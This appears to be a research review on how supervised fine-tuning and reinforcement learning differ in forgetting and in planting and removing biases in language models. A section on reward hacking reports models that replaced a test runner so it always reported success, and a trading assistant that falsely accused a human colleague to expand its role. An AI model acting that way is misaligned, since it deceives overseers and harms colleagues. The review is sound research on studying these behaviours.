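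A small model that had seen all three formats was answering almost entirely in the TinyGSM style after less than one pass through the problems. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some of the prose answers. The larger model with the same earlier training moved to prose instead, although prose had been its rarest format and had been less accurate than TinyGSM.

RL did not always move a model to its most common answer format, or to its most accurate one. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL moved it to TinyGSM. A second model, trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 before RL, began with similar proportions, but RL moved it to OpenMathInstruct1, even though TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start. The second model ended up less accurate than the first.

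The reweighting formula doesn't predict such takeovers. If two formats both produce correct answers to a problem, those answers earn the same reward and should keep their relative frequencies. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation, arguing that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure. In a sunk-cost experiment, RL might therefore settle on one of the model's existing reasons for finishing, and it might not be possible to predict which one from the starting rates. Two reward-trained models with equal bias rates could settle on different reasons just because they were trained with different seeds.

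### Two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Forward KL, written KL(target ‖ model), averages over the target's answers, so it is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target often gives. Reverse KL, written KL(model ‖ target), averages over the model's own answers, so it is large when the model often gives an answer that the target rarely gives.

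SFT minimises forward KL, with the examples as the target. As Chen and colleagues show by rearranging the RL objective, RL with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL, with the reweighted distribution π* from the formula above as the target:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained, so only the reverse KL is left to minimise.

An invented example of a target with two peaks shows why the direction matters. Nearly all of the target's answers are "finish" or "stop", in almost equal numbers, and very few recommend building half a plane.

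| | "Finish" | "Build half" | "Stop" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.9% | 0.2% | 49.9% | – | – |
| Spread-out model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Concentrated model | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favours the spread-out model, which covers both peaks but makes a nonsensical recommendation, half a plane, a third of the time. Reverse KL favours the concentrated model, which avoids that nonsense but gives one peak almost no probability. On this account, RL should forget more than SFT, because it can lose an old peak as it concentrates on a new one.

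Chen and colleagues tested this with simulated bell curves, one representing old knowledge and the other a new task. When the model could form only one peak, it kept more of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL, as usually expected. By the time it had learned the new task to a set level, it had lost 0.64 of that overlap under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. The result reversed when the model had two peaks from the start. Forward KL moved probability from the old peak to the new one and lost 0.12 of the overlap, while reverse KL mostly moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old peak in place. But when the spare peak started further from the new task's peak, reverse KL damaged the old peak too.

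A language model can presumably produce many kinds of answer, so the second simulation seems closer to practice. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) supports it by proving that the disturbance to the old peak under reverse KL shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart. However, the proof assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, so part of the protection comes from that assumption.

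### Why RL disturbs old abilities less

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting under both SFT and RL. Their most detailed tests used a toy problem in which a small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. If the digit was even, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so there were many ways to be right. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

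The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%, and the change in the network's internal activity at most 55%. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, KL divergence explained 71%.

They also calculated which digit labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it leads the model to give, which SFT can copy. The researchers proved, under simplifying conditions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting one, even without a KL penalty.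 The proof uses KL(π ‖ π₀), but the best predictor of forgetting was the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π). In the toy problem, the two predicted forgetting about equally well, at 93% and 96%.

Chen and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to on-policy data. They trained models to follow instructions (IFEval), answer general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or play the Countdown number game, then measured the average loss in score on the other tasks and on tests of mathematics and safety. The SFT examples came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

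| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

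Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less than those trained with GRPO, but also forgot little. On-policy data was the remaining difference, and SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

The two teams agree that on-policy data helps but disagree on whether KL divergence explains why. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained a small Llama model on MMLU, examples from the larger model moved it further than its own answers did (a KL divergence of 48.4 against 39.3) but lowered its performance on other tasks less (by 28.9 points against 34.6). The correlation may understate the relationship because it pools all the tasks, and SFT on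 Countdown produced KL divergences of around 800 to 1,250, many times larger than on the other two tasks.

#### Does SFT replace what RL amplifies?

Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that GRPO amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces old ones with new ones. They trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with both methods on the same school mathematics questions. The SFT examples were solutions from DeepSeek R1, a much stronger model.

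| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, 1 pass | SFT, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

The results broadly match those of the other studies, but GRPO lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points in this study. The KL divergence from the starting model rose early and steeply under SFT, while under GRPO it rose slowly and reached a much lower level.

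The evidence for "replacing" is weaker. SFT changed the weights roughly 40 to 50 times as much as GRPO did, but its learning rate was also 50 times as high, because each method failed to learn well at the other's rate. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They suspected that SFT had overwritten facts stored in the model's middle layers, but when they froze parts of those layers during SFT, some scores rose and others fell. OLMo had also been through RL on problems with checkable answers before these experiments, which may have limited what further RL could change.

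#### Disagreements about the cause

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* reports a case where RL preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT did, despite a larger KL divergence. After RL, the model still used 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) in its original circuit for the task, compared with 52% after SFT. But the RL began from the SFT model, so this compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL. If the figures are right, RL restored some of what SFT had disrupted.

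Another possible cause is the style of the examples. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which every example is correct. SFT still causes forgetting in this model because it also fits preferences between equally correct wordings, which shifts the boundary between right and wrong answers on other tasks. RL does not cause this forgetting because it treats equally correct answers alike. This explanation is consistent with the invented case in which SFT taught one particular argument for finishing the plane, though nobody has tested the mechanism there.

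The advantage may also depend on the tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation, geometry and reading financial charts. Standard RL lost substantial ability on earlier tasks. GRPO's KL penalty applies only to prompts from the current task, so it slowed learning without preventing this loss. The researchers also proved that the KL divergence measured on an earlier task limits the loss of ability on that task. The divergence on the new task, which Shenfeld and colleagues used, is a good substitute only when the tasks are similar.

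RL and SFT may hardly differ when the training task is narrow. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares them on choosing and filling in software commands. On datasets not used for training, GRPO, an RL method, gave the best result in 29 of 54 comparisons and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one percentage point.

### From old abilities to new biases

Most of these experiments measure how well old abilities survive while a model learns something new. In a persistence study, the bias is the old behaviour and counter-training is the new task, so their results apply most directly to the choice of counter-training. They suggest that training on an unrelated task would erase less of a bias with RL than with SFT, however the model learned the bias. They don't show whether a bias taught by RL is harder to erase.

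The experiments by Luo and colleagues are more relevant, because the models learned the earlier tasks by RL and then lost some of that ability. But the comparison models learned both the earlier and the later tasks by SFT, so any difference could come from how the models learned a skill or from how they were trained afterwards. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar loss for behaviour learned through RL from human preferences. Further training on school mathematics lowered the models' scores for safety and helpfulness. The scores fell more when the training moved the models further, as measured by KL divergence, and fell less in larger models.

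A bias may fade differently from an ability, since in de la Fuente and Conmy's study, later SFT erased most of the good behaviour without harming the model's abilities. A habit's effect on reward may also matter. In *PRIOR* (2026), SFT taught three versions of a model to use tools, from examples with few, a moderate number of, or many tool calls. The same RL, which rewarded only correct final answers, then made tool use more common in the first version, less common in the second and very rare in the third, although all three reached similar accuracy in training. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, tool use grows only if answers with tools succeed more often than answers without. By the same reasoning, RL on business tasks might remove a sunk-cost error taught by demonstration if the error lowers the model's reward, but leave it in place if it doesn't affect the reward.

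#### What the formula predicts for removal

The reweighting formula alone gives no reason to expect a rewarded bias to outlast a demonstrated one. Suppose both arms are biased 93% of the time on every prompt. Counter-training then gives a reward of one point for each unbiased answer, with β = 0.25 and the KL penalty measured from the biased model. This divides the odds of a biased answer by 54.6, so both arms return to giving biased answers 20% of the time.

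The arms would respond differently to counter-training if their biases were distributed differently across prompts, even with the same average. Suppose the demonstration arm is biased 99.99% of the time on 93% of the prompts and never on the rest. Its average is also 93%, but the same counter-training lowers the rate on the affected prompts only to 99.5%, so the average barely changes. The demonstrated bias would look far more durable only because SFT had made it more extreme on most prompts.

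RL's conservatism protects old abilities, but it can also make RL weak at removing a learned behavior, as it often was with the planted hint-following. A shortage of good answers also held back RL on ordinary skills in two other papers. In *Selective Left-Shift* (2026), the model made too many syntax errors in an uncommon programming language. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), the starting model nearly always scored badly.

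### What each hypothesis predicts

If RL reaches a given bias rate with a smaller change to the model than demonstration does, the bias might be easy to reverse because the change is small. Or it might last because RL strengthened a tendency that the model already had and that later training doesn't specifically counteract. The idea that RL is weak at removing a bias is a separate hypothesis about the counter-training, and it applies to both arms.

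| Hypothesis | New kinds of input | Counter-training | Opposing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change is easy to reverse | The rewarded bias fades faster away from the training subjects | The rewarded bias goes first, even under unrelated training | A warning brings the reward arm close to its starting rate |
| An existing tendency is hard to dislodge | The rewarded bias appears wherever the starting model already leaned that way | The rewarded bias outlasts the demonstrated one, especially under unrelated training | A warning works no better than it did on the starting model, and many ordinary prompts bring the bias back |
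| RL removes behaviour weakly | No difference between the arms | Both biases survive RL better than SFT, and the arm with fewer unbiased answers survives it best | After counter-training by RL, cues that it didn't cover still bring out the bias in both arms |

Unrelated training separates the first two hypotheses most clearly, because they predict opposite results and neither arm's bias is corrected directly. This training should use SFT, since RL might erase too little of either bias to show a difference. If the examples' style matters, the result would be harder to interpret. Unrelated training on the model's own answers could undo the style the demonstration arm picked up from its examples and remove the bias along with it, even if the bias itself was no more fragile than the reward arm's.

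The control suggested earlier for OpenAI's trait-trained model could show whether any advantage of reward comes from RL itself. SFT would train a fresh copy of the starting model on the reward arm's biased answers until the two models' bias rates matched. If the copy's bias lasted as long as the reward arm's, the kind of answers it was trained on would explain the durability, as it seems to explain forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. If the copy's bias faded sooner, RL would have changed the model in a way that SFT on the same answers doesn't reproduce.

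## How far do results from deliberately biased models apply to ordinary ones?

Most of the experiments described so far deliberately trained a flaw into a finished model, using a narrow set of examples or a reward designed to produce it. A released model's bias may instead have come from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), SFT, RL, or all three. A flaw added on purpose may be easier or harder to remove than one the model picked up by accident.

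### Traces of narrow training

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 model organisms with their original models. The organisms had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a word-guessing game. The researchers ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated passages and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words. When they translated this difference into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were related to the training topic. A GPT-5 agent with this information worked out the general purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, although it could send ten times as many prompts. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none.

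The likely cause is that all the examples share a subject, so a model can predict them better by always expecting that subject. In support of this, Minder and colleagues found that removing the difference made three models worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text.

A planted bias could look fragile if the model has also learned to expect the subject of its training texts, such as business memos, everywhere. Later training on any other subject will teach the model to stop expecting memos, and might remove part of the bias too. A bias spread thinly through varied training data would not have this weakness. All 33 organisms learned from fixed texts, so we don't know whether training by reward leaves similar traces.

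Mixing in ordinary text removed most of the traces. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training topic. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when ordinary text was mixed into its training data.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. The researchers planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. Even before chat data was added, these models had almost no readable traces, perhaps because the researchers trained them only on the choice of answer. Adding chat data made the models' reasoning less like the original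 model's in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of the added answers. With one dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

The two recommendations are compatible if the added text is in the model's own style. De la Fuente and Conmy got good results by mixing in answers the model had written itself, and the same method might dilute a planted bias without introducing a different style.

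Two models can show a bias at the same rate even if training has damaged one of them more in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace show two models with the same planted quirk about baking cakes. Both display it about 71% of the time, but on ordinary questions one responds normally and the other repeats itself. In their medical experiments, DPO preserved more of the original model's medical accuracy than SFT did for all three biases. If the model trained by demonstration is more damaged than the one trained by reward, later training may change its bias simply by repairing the damage.

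### Overtraining and the choice of data

Narrow training does not always produce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found it in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. They counted a model only if it scored significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code with both of two random seeds. Three other models did so with just one seed.

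Misalignment also tended to appear late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of about 40 updates but was not yet detectably more misaligned than the control. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A model that is still trained on demonstrations long after it has learned a bias could therefore show side effects that an ordinary developer would avoid by stopping sooner.

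The figure of two in 12 applies to insecure code, not to narrow training in general. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time. Stopping early may also help less with such data, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when models were trained on medical data.

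### Biases that begin in pretraining

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where cognitive biases come from by swapping the instruction data of two models, T5-11B and OLMo-7B. The original instruction training had affected the two models in opposite ways. On a test of belief bias, in which prior beliefs sway a judgement of whether an argument is valid, T5's score had risen from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1.

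The researchers trained each model on both instruction datasets, with three seeds, and measured 32 biases, including framing, anchoring and loss aversion. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data were not the main cause. Versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had trained on two shared datasets supported this result.

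This is good evidence that general instruction data does not determine a model's biases. The experiment leaves open whether targeted training can add a bias, because it used no RL and no data chosen to teach one. T5 and OLMo differ in size and design as well as in their pretraining text.

A bias from pretraining may also be more stable than one acquired later. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to repeat one answer when many would do. Asked 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, the SFT version of Olmo-3-7B chose the monarch every time. It still chose the monarch in 93% of 30 everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of trials, but in only 13% of everyday situations. They called biases like the one for the monarch deep and biases like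 the one for 42 shallow.

They tested 4,442 such questions after each stage of Olmo's training. Deep biases affected 9.8% of the questions after pretraining and 12.6% after the final RL stage. Shallow biases affected 8.0% after pretraining, 25.0% after SFT and 38.9% after RL. Deep biases were also more likely to match the pretrained model's top answer. Later training mostly added shallow biases, so a bias planted late might resemble those.

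Vo and colleagues conclude that deep biases are harder to remove. Further SFT for diversity reduced deep bias by 4.5 percentage points and shallow bias by 10.3, and a prompt for the same purpose reduced them by 1.6 and 5.8 points. But shallow biases were more common to begin with, so comparing the share of each bias that remained would be fairer than comparing percentage points. If these are reductions in the shares of all questions after SFT, the further SFT removed nearly the same proportion of deep biases (about 42%) as of shallow ones (about 41%), while the prompt removed about 15% and 23%.

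A bias can also come from post-training. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), a preference for harmless options appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct mainly at the DPO stage. The related Think model went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring it. The Instruct model's DPO data ranked an assistant's replies, while the Think model's ranked the quality of reasoning, so the content of a training stage may matter more than its method.

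### Rewards that don't pay for the bias

Ordinary RL rewards things like correct solutions, so any effect on bias is incidental. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found such an effect in two families of open models, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. They measured how much a hint such as "I think the answer is B" raised the probability of a wrong answer. The final RL stage, which rewarded answers that could be checked automatically, made the hints more influential in 12 of 13 tests, and the increase was significant in 11 of them. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights changed 45 times less during RL than those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

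Most of the pretrained models already followed misleading hints in plain text, before any fine-tuning, and a few of the same attention heads accounted for much of the effect in most models. In the chat format, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers for a hint to change. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200 general assistant examples with no misleading hints, it followed hints in the chat format as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples.

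To find out what RL had changed, the researchers ran the models from before and after RL with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When prompts hinted at an answer, swapping the patterns moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's level of bias. RL seems to have changed how strongly the models used an existing mechanism. There is no simple answer to whether demonstration or reward taught this bias, because pretraining supplied it, SFT brought it out in chat, and RL strengthened it.

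### Three studies of cheating, and what the models had read

Reward hacking seems closer to ordinary RL, because the model is rewarded for passing tests and can discover that cheating works. But in most of the experiments, researchers also told the models how to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the company's own coding environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the results with open models. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no descriptions of the cheats. The table also includes Jose and Stastny's experiments.

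| Study | Models | Descriptions of the cheats | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Synthetic documents before RL, or hints in the prompt | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 (7B, 32B), GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | About 70,000 synthetic documents, hints in the prompt, or both | Inconsistent |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Hints in the prompt, with or without about 56,000 synthetic documents | Clear, and greater with the documents |
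| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | None | Almost none |

Models learned to cheat in all four studies, but the wider effects varied greatly. In the documents-only setting of Golechha and colleagues, the Olmo models averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% misalignment across several tests. Much of this came from one test, in which a trading assistant can falsely accuse a human colleague to expand its own role. The models did so in 15% to 65% of trials. On the standard questions about emergent misalignment, they scored only 2.1% to 3.5%.

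Yudelson and Ivanov used a wider range of programming tasks, and their two models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi, found many ways to cheat. GPT-OSS 120b replaced the program that ran the tests on its code with one that always reported success. Yet both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from failures on one test that Kimi had also shown before training. The researchers also told the models that cheating was evil while continuing to reward it. Cheating fell briefly and then recovered, and results on the other tests were essentially unchanged.

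One explanation is that the descriptions taught models to see reward hacking as a sign of bad character, so they may have taken on more of that character when they learned to cheat. A model that finds the cheats by itself may learn only how to cheat. Jose and Stastny's results fit this explanation. Models that had read the documents approving of reward hacking scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misalignment.

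The choice of model could also explain much of the pattern. Both the UK study and the RL-only study used GPT-OSS 120b. Golechha and colleagues found that its misalignment increased only minimally with hints in the prompt, and decreased with both documents and hints. So learning to cheat did not make this model much more misaligned, even with descriptions of the cheats.

Yudelson and Ivanov report that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) like that used in the original research on emergent misalignment made both Kimi and GPT-OSS 120b broadly misaligned. This suggests that demonstration and reward may affect the same models differently, but the SFT did not teach the same cheating as the reward training. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found no consistent misalignment in the GPT-OSS models they trained on insecure code.

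Descriptions also had a second, more practical effect. In the UK study, neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone, but both did when the prompt included hints, presumably because the hints made them try the cheats more often. A study of sunk cost could test for both effects by comparing a model trained on essays defending persistence with one that learns to finish projects from reward alone.

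### How much does RL change in a released model?

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported an experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Its researchers gave the pretrained versions only Gemini's SFT and compared them with the released versions, which had also gone through the other training stages, including RL. They tested refusals, responses to ethical dilemmas, cheating on a programming task and behaviour on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and released models scored very similarly.

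If this were true of models generally, an unwanted habit in a released model would more likely come from pretraining or SFT than from reward. The researchers don't claim that it holds for other model families or even for future versions of Gemini. A reader of the post objected that Google's safety RL may simply be ineffective, in which case the result would apply only to one developer's RL. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, because the researchers report no scores for the pretrained models alone.

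Research on open models gives the finding some support. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT largely set the values that models expressed. Preference training on widely used datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers made the values in those answers differ more, preference training overrode the values from SFT. The small effect of the later stages therefore seems to depend on their data. Tulu and OLMo are a clearer exception, because the RL stage itself strengthened the hints in them.

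Models with similar scores can also differ in persistence. OpenAI's trait-trained model was only slightly better than its comparison model under ordinary prompts but far better under hostile ones. Google DeepMind's comparison could have missed such a difference.

Reward may also have influenced a model that had no RL after SFT, because SFT data often contains answers from other models, which may themselves have gone through RL. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing undesirable model-written answers from the SFT data often worked surprisingly poorly, though it worked well in Countdown, where an exact check could find every cheat. If neither the examples nor their faults are easy to trace, a developer may be unable to tell whether a bias began with demonstration or reward.

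### One stage after another

Developers normally apply SFT and then RL to the same model, so separate demonstration and reward arms are a simplification. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how the order of stages affects persistence. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They always began with SFT, then applied DPO, GRPO, both, or more SFT, and varied the share of examples that favoured each group.

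They then tried to reverse the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many answers that had matched the model's preferred party switched to the other party's, averaged over models that had gone through two stages.

| Leaning after first stage | Final leaning | Prompt to override | Last stage's weight change scaled down | Opposing fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 39% | 13% | 29% |
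| Democratic | Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2% | 59% | 37% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10% | 11% | 36% |
| Republican | Republican | 2% | 0% | 20% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6% | 48% | 35% |

Models with the same final leaning could differ greatly in stability. Models that started with a clear leaning resisted the prompt better than those that started neutral, even if the second stage reversed that leaning. Opposing fine-tuning changed the fewest answers when both stages taught the same leaning. Scaling down the last stage brings back the first stage's preference, so the high figures for the reversed models in that column are expected. The methods used after the first stage explained little of the variation.

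This supports the idea that a bias is harder to remove when it agrees with an earlier tendency. It doesn't show that demonstration makes a preference last, because SFT was always the first stage, and the order may have mattered instead. To separate the two explanations, some models would have to first learn the preference by reward, after just enough neutral SFT to answer in the right format.

The method mattered more when Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to remove an existing preference with balanced data. A second round of SFT restored a roughly even balance whatever the starting preference. DPO left most of the preference in place, and in some sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of opinions restored the balance. The order of the stages also mattered. After SFT on a balanced model, DPO followed by GRPO exaggerated the majority opinion less than GRPO followed by DPO. The researchers suggest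 that DPO makes a model's answers so predictable that GRPO has little variety to work with.

### What a more realistic experiment would change

A realistic experiment could start from an open model such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data and a checkpoint after each stage. Researchers would run its normal training four times: once unchanged, once with biased examples in the SFT data, once with a reward that favours the bias, and once with both. The biased examples would make up a small part of the SFT data. The model would earn reward for a result that the bias helps it reach, such as completing projects in a simulated company. No prompt or document would describe the bias.

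In this design, RL follows SFT, so a bias learned in SFT goes through further training and a bias learned in RL does not. A difference between them could therefore reflect how recently the model learned the bias. All four models would need the same ordinary training after RL, and an extra group could receive its biased examples in a late round of SFT, when the others receive the biased reward.

Another version could plant the bias earlier. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described Gemini as having chosen traits, then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated them. The traits carried over to situations unlike those in training. Comparing early and late planting would directly test whether a bias lasts longer when the model acquires it before most of its other training.

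Before testing persistence, researchers would check each model for damage. Like Wang, Bau and Wallace, they could measure its general knowledge, the quality of its ordinary conversation, and how closely its reasoning and internal activity resemble the original model's. A damaged model may be repairable. In one of Wang, Bau and Wallace's models, moving the weights a fifth of the way back towards the original left the planted age bias about as strong as before and brought the other measures closer to the original model's. It is unknown how this repair affects persistence, so any repair should be applied equally to the models trained by demonstration and those trained by reward.

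The most direct check on laboratory results would compare a planted bias with a natural one. Suppose a released model already favours one kind of error in 60% of its answers. Researchers could plant a different error at the same rate and apply the same counter-training to both. They would need to repeat this with several pairs of biases, because some biases last longer than others whatever their origin. If the planted errors consistently disappeared much sooner, experiments on deliberately biased models would underestimate how hard ordinary biases are to remove.

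A realistic reward may raise the bias rate by only a few percentage points, which would make it hard to measure reliably what share of that increase remains after later training. Researchers could therefore use strongly biased models to identify which differences between demonstration and reward to look for, then use a larger number of runs to test those differences in an ordinary sequence of training stages.
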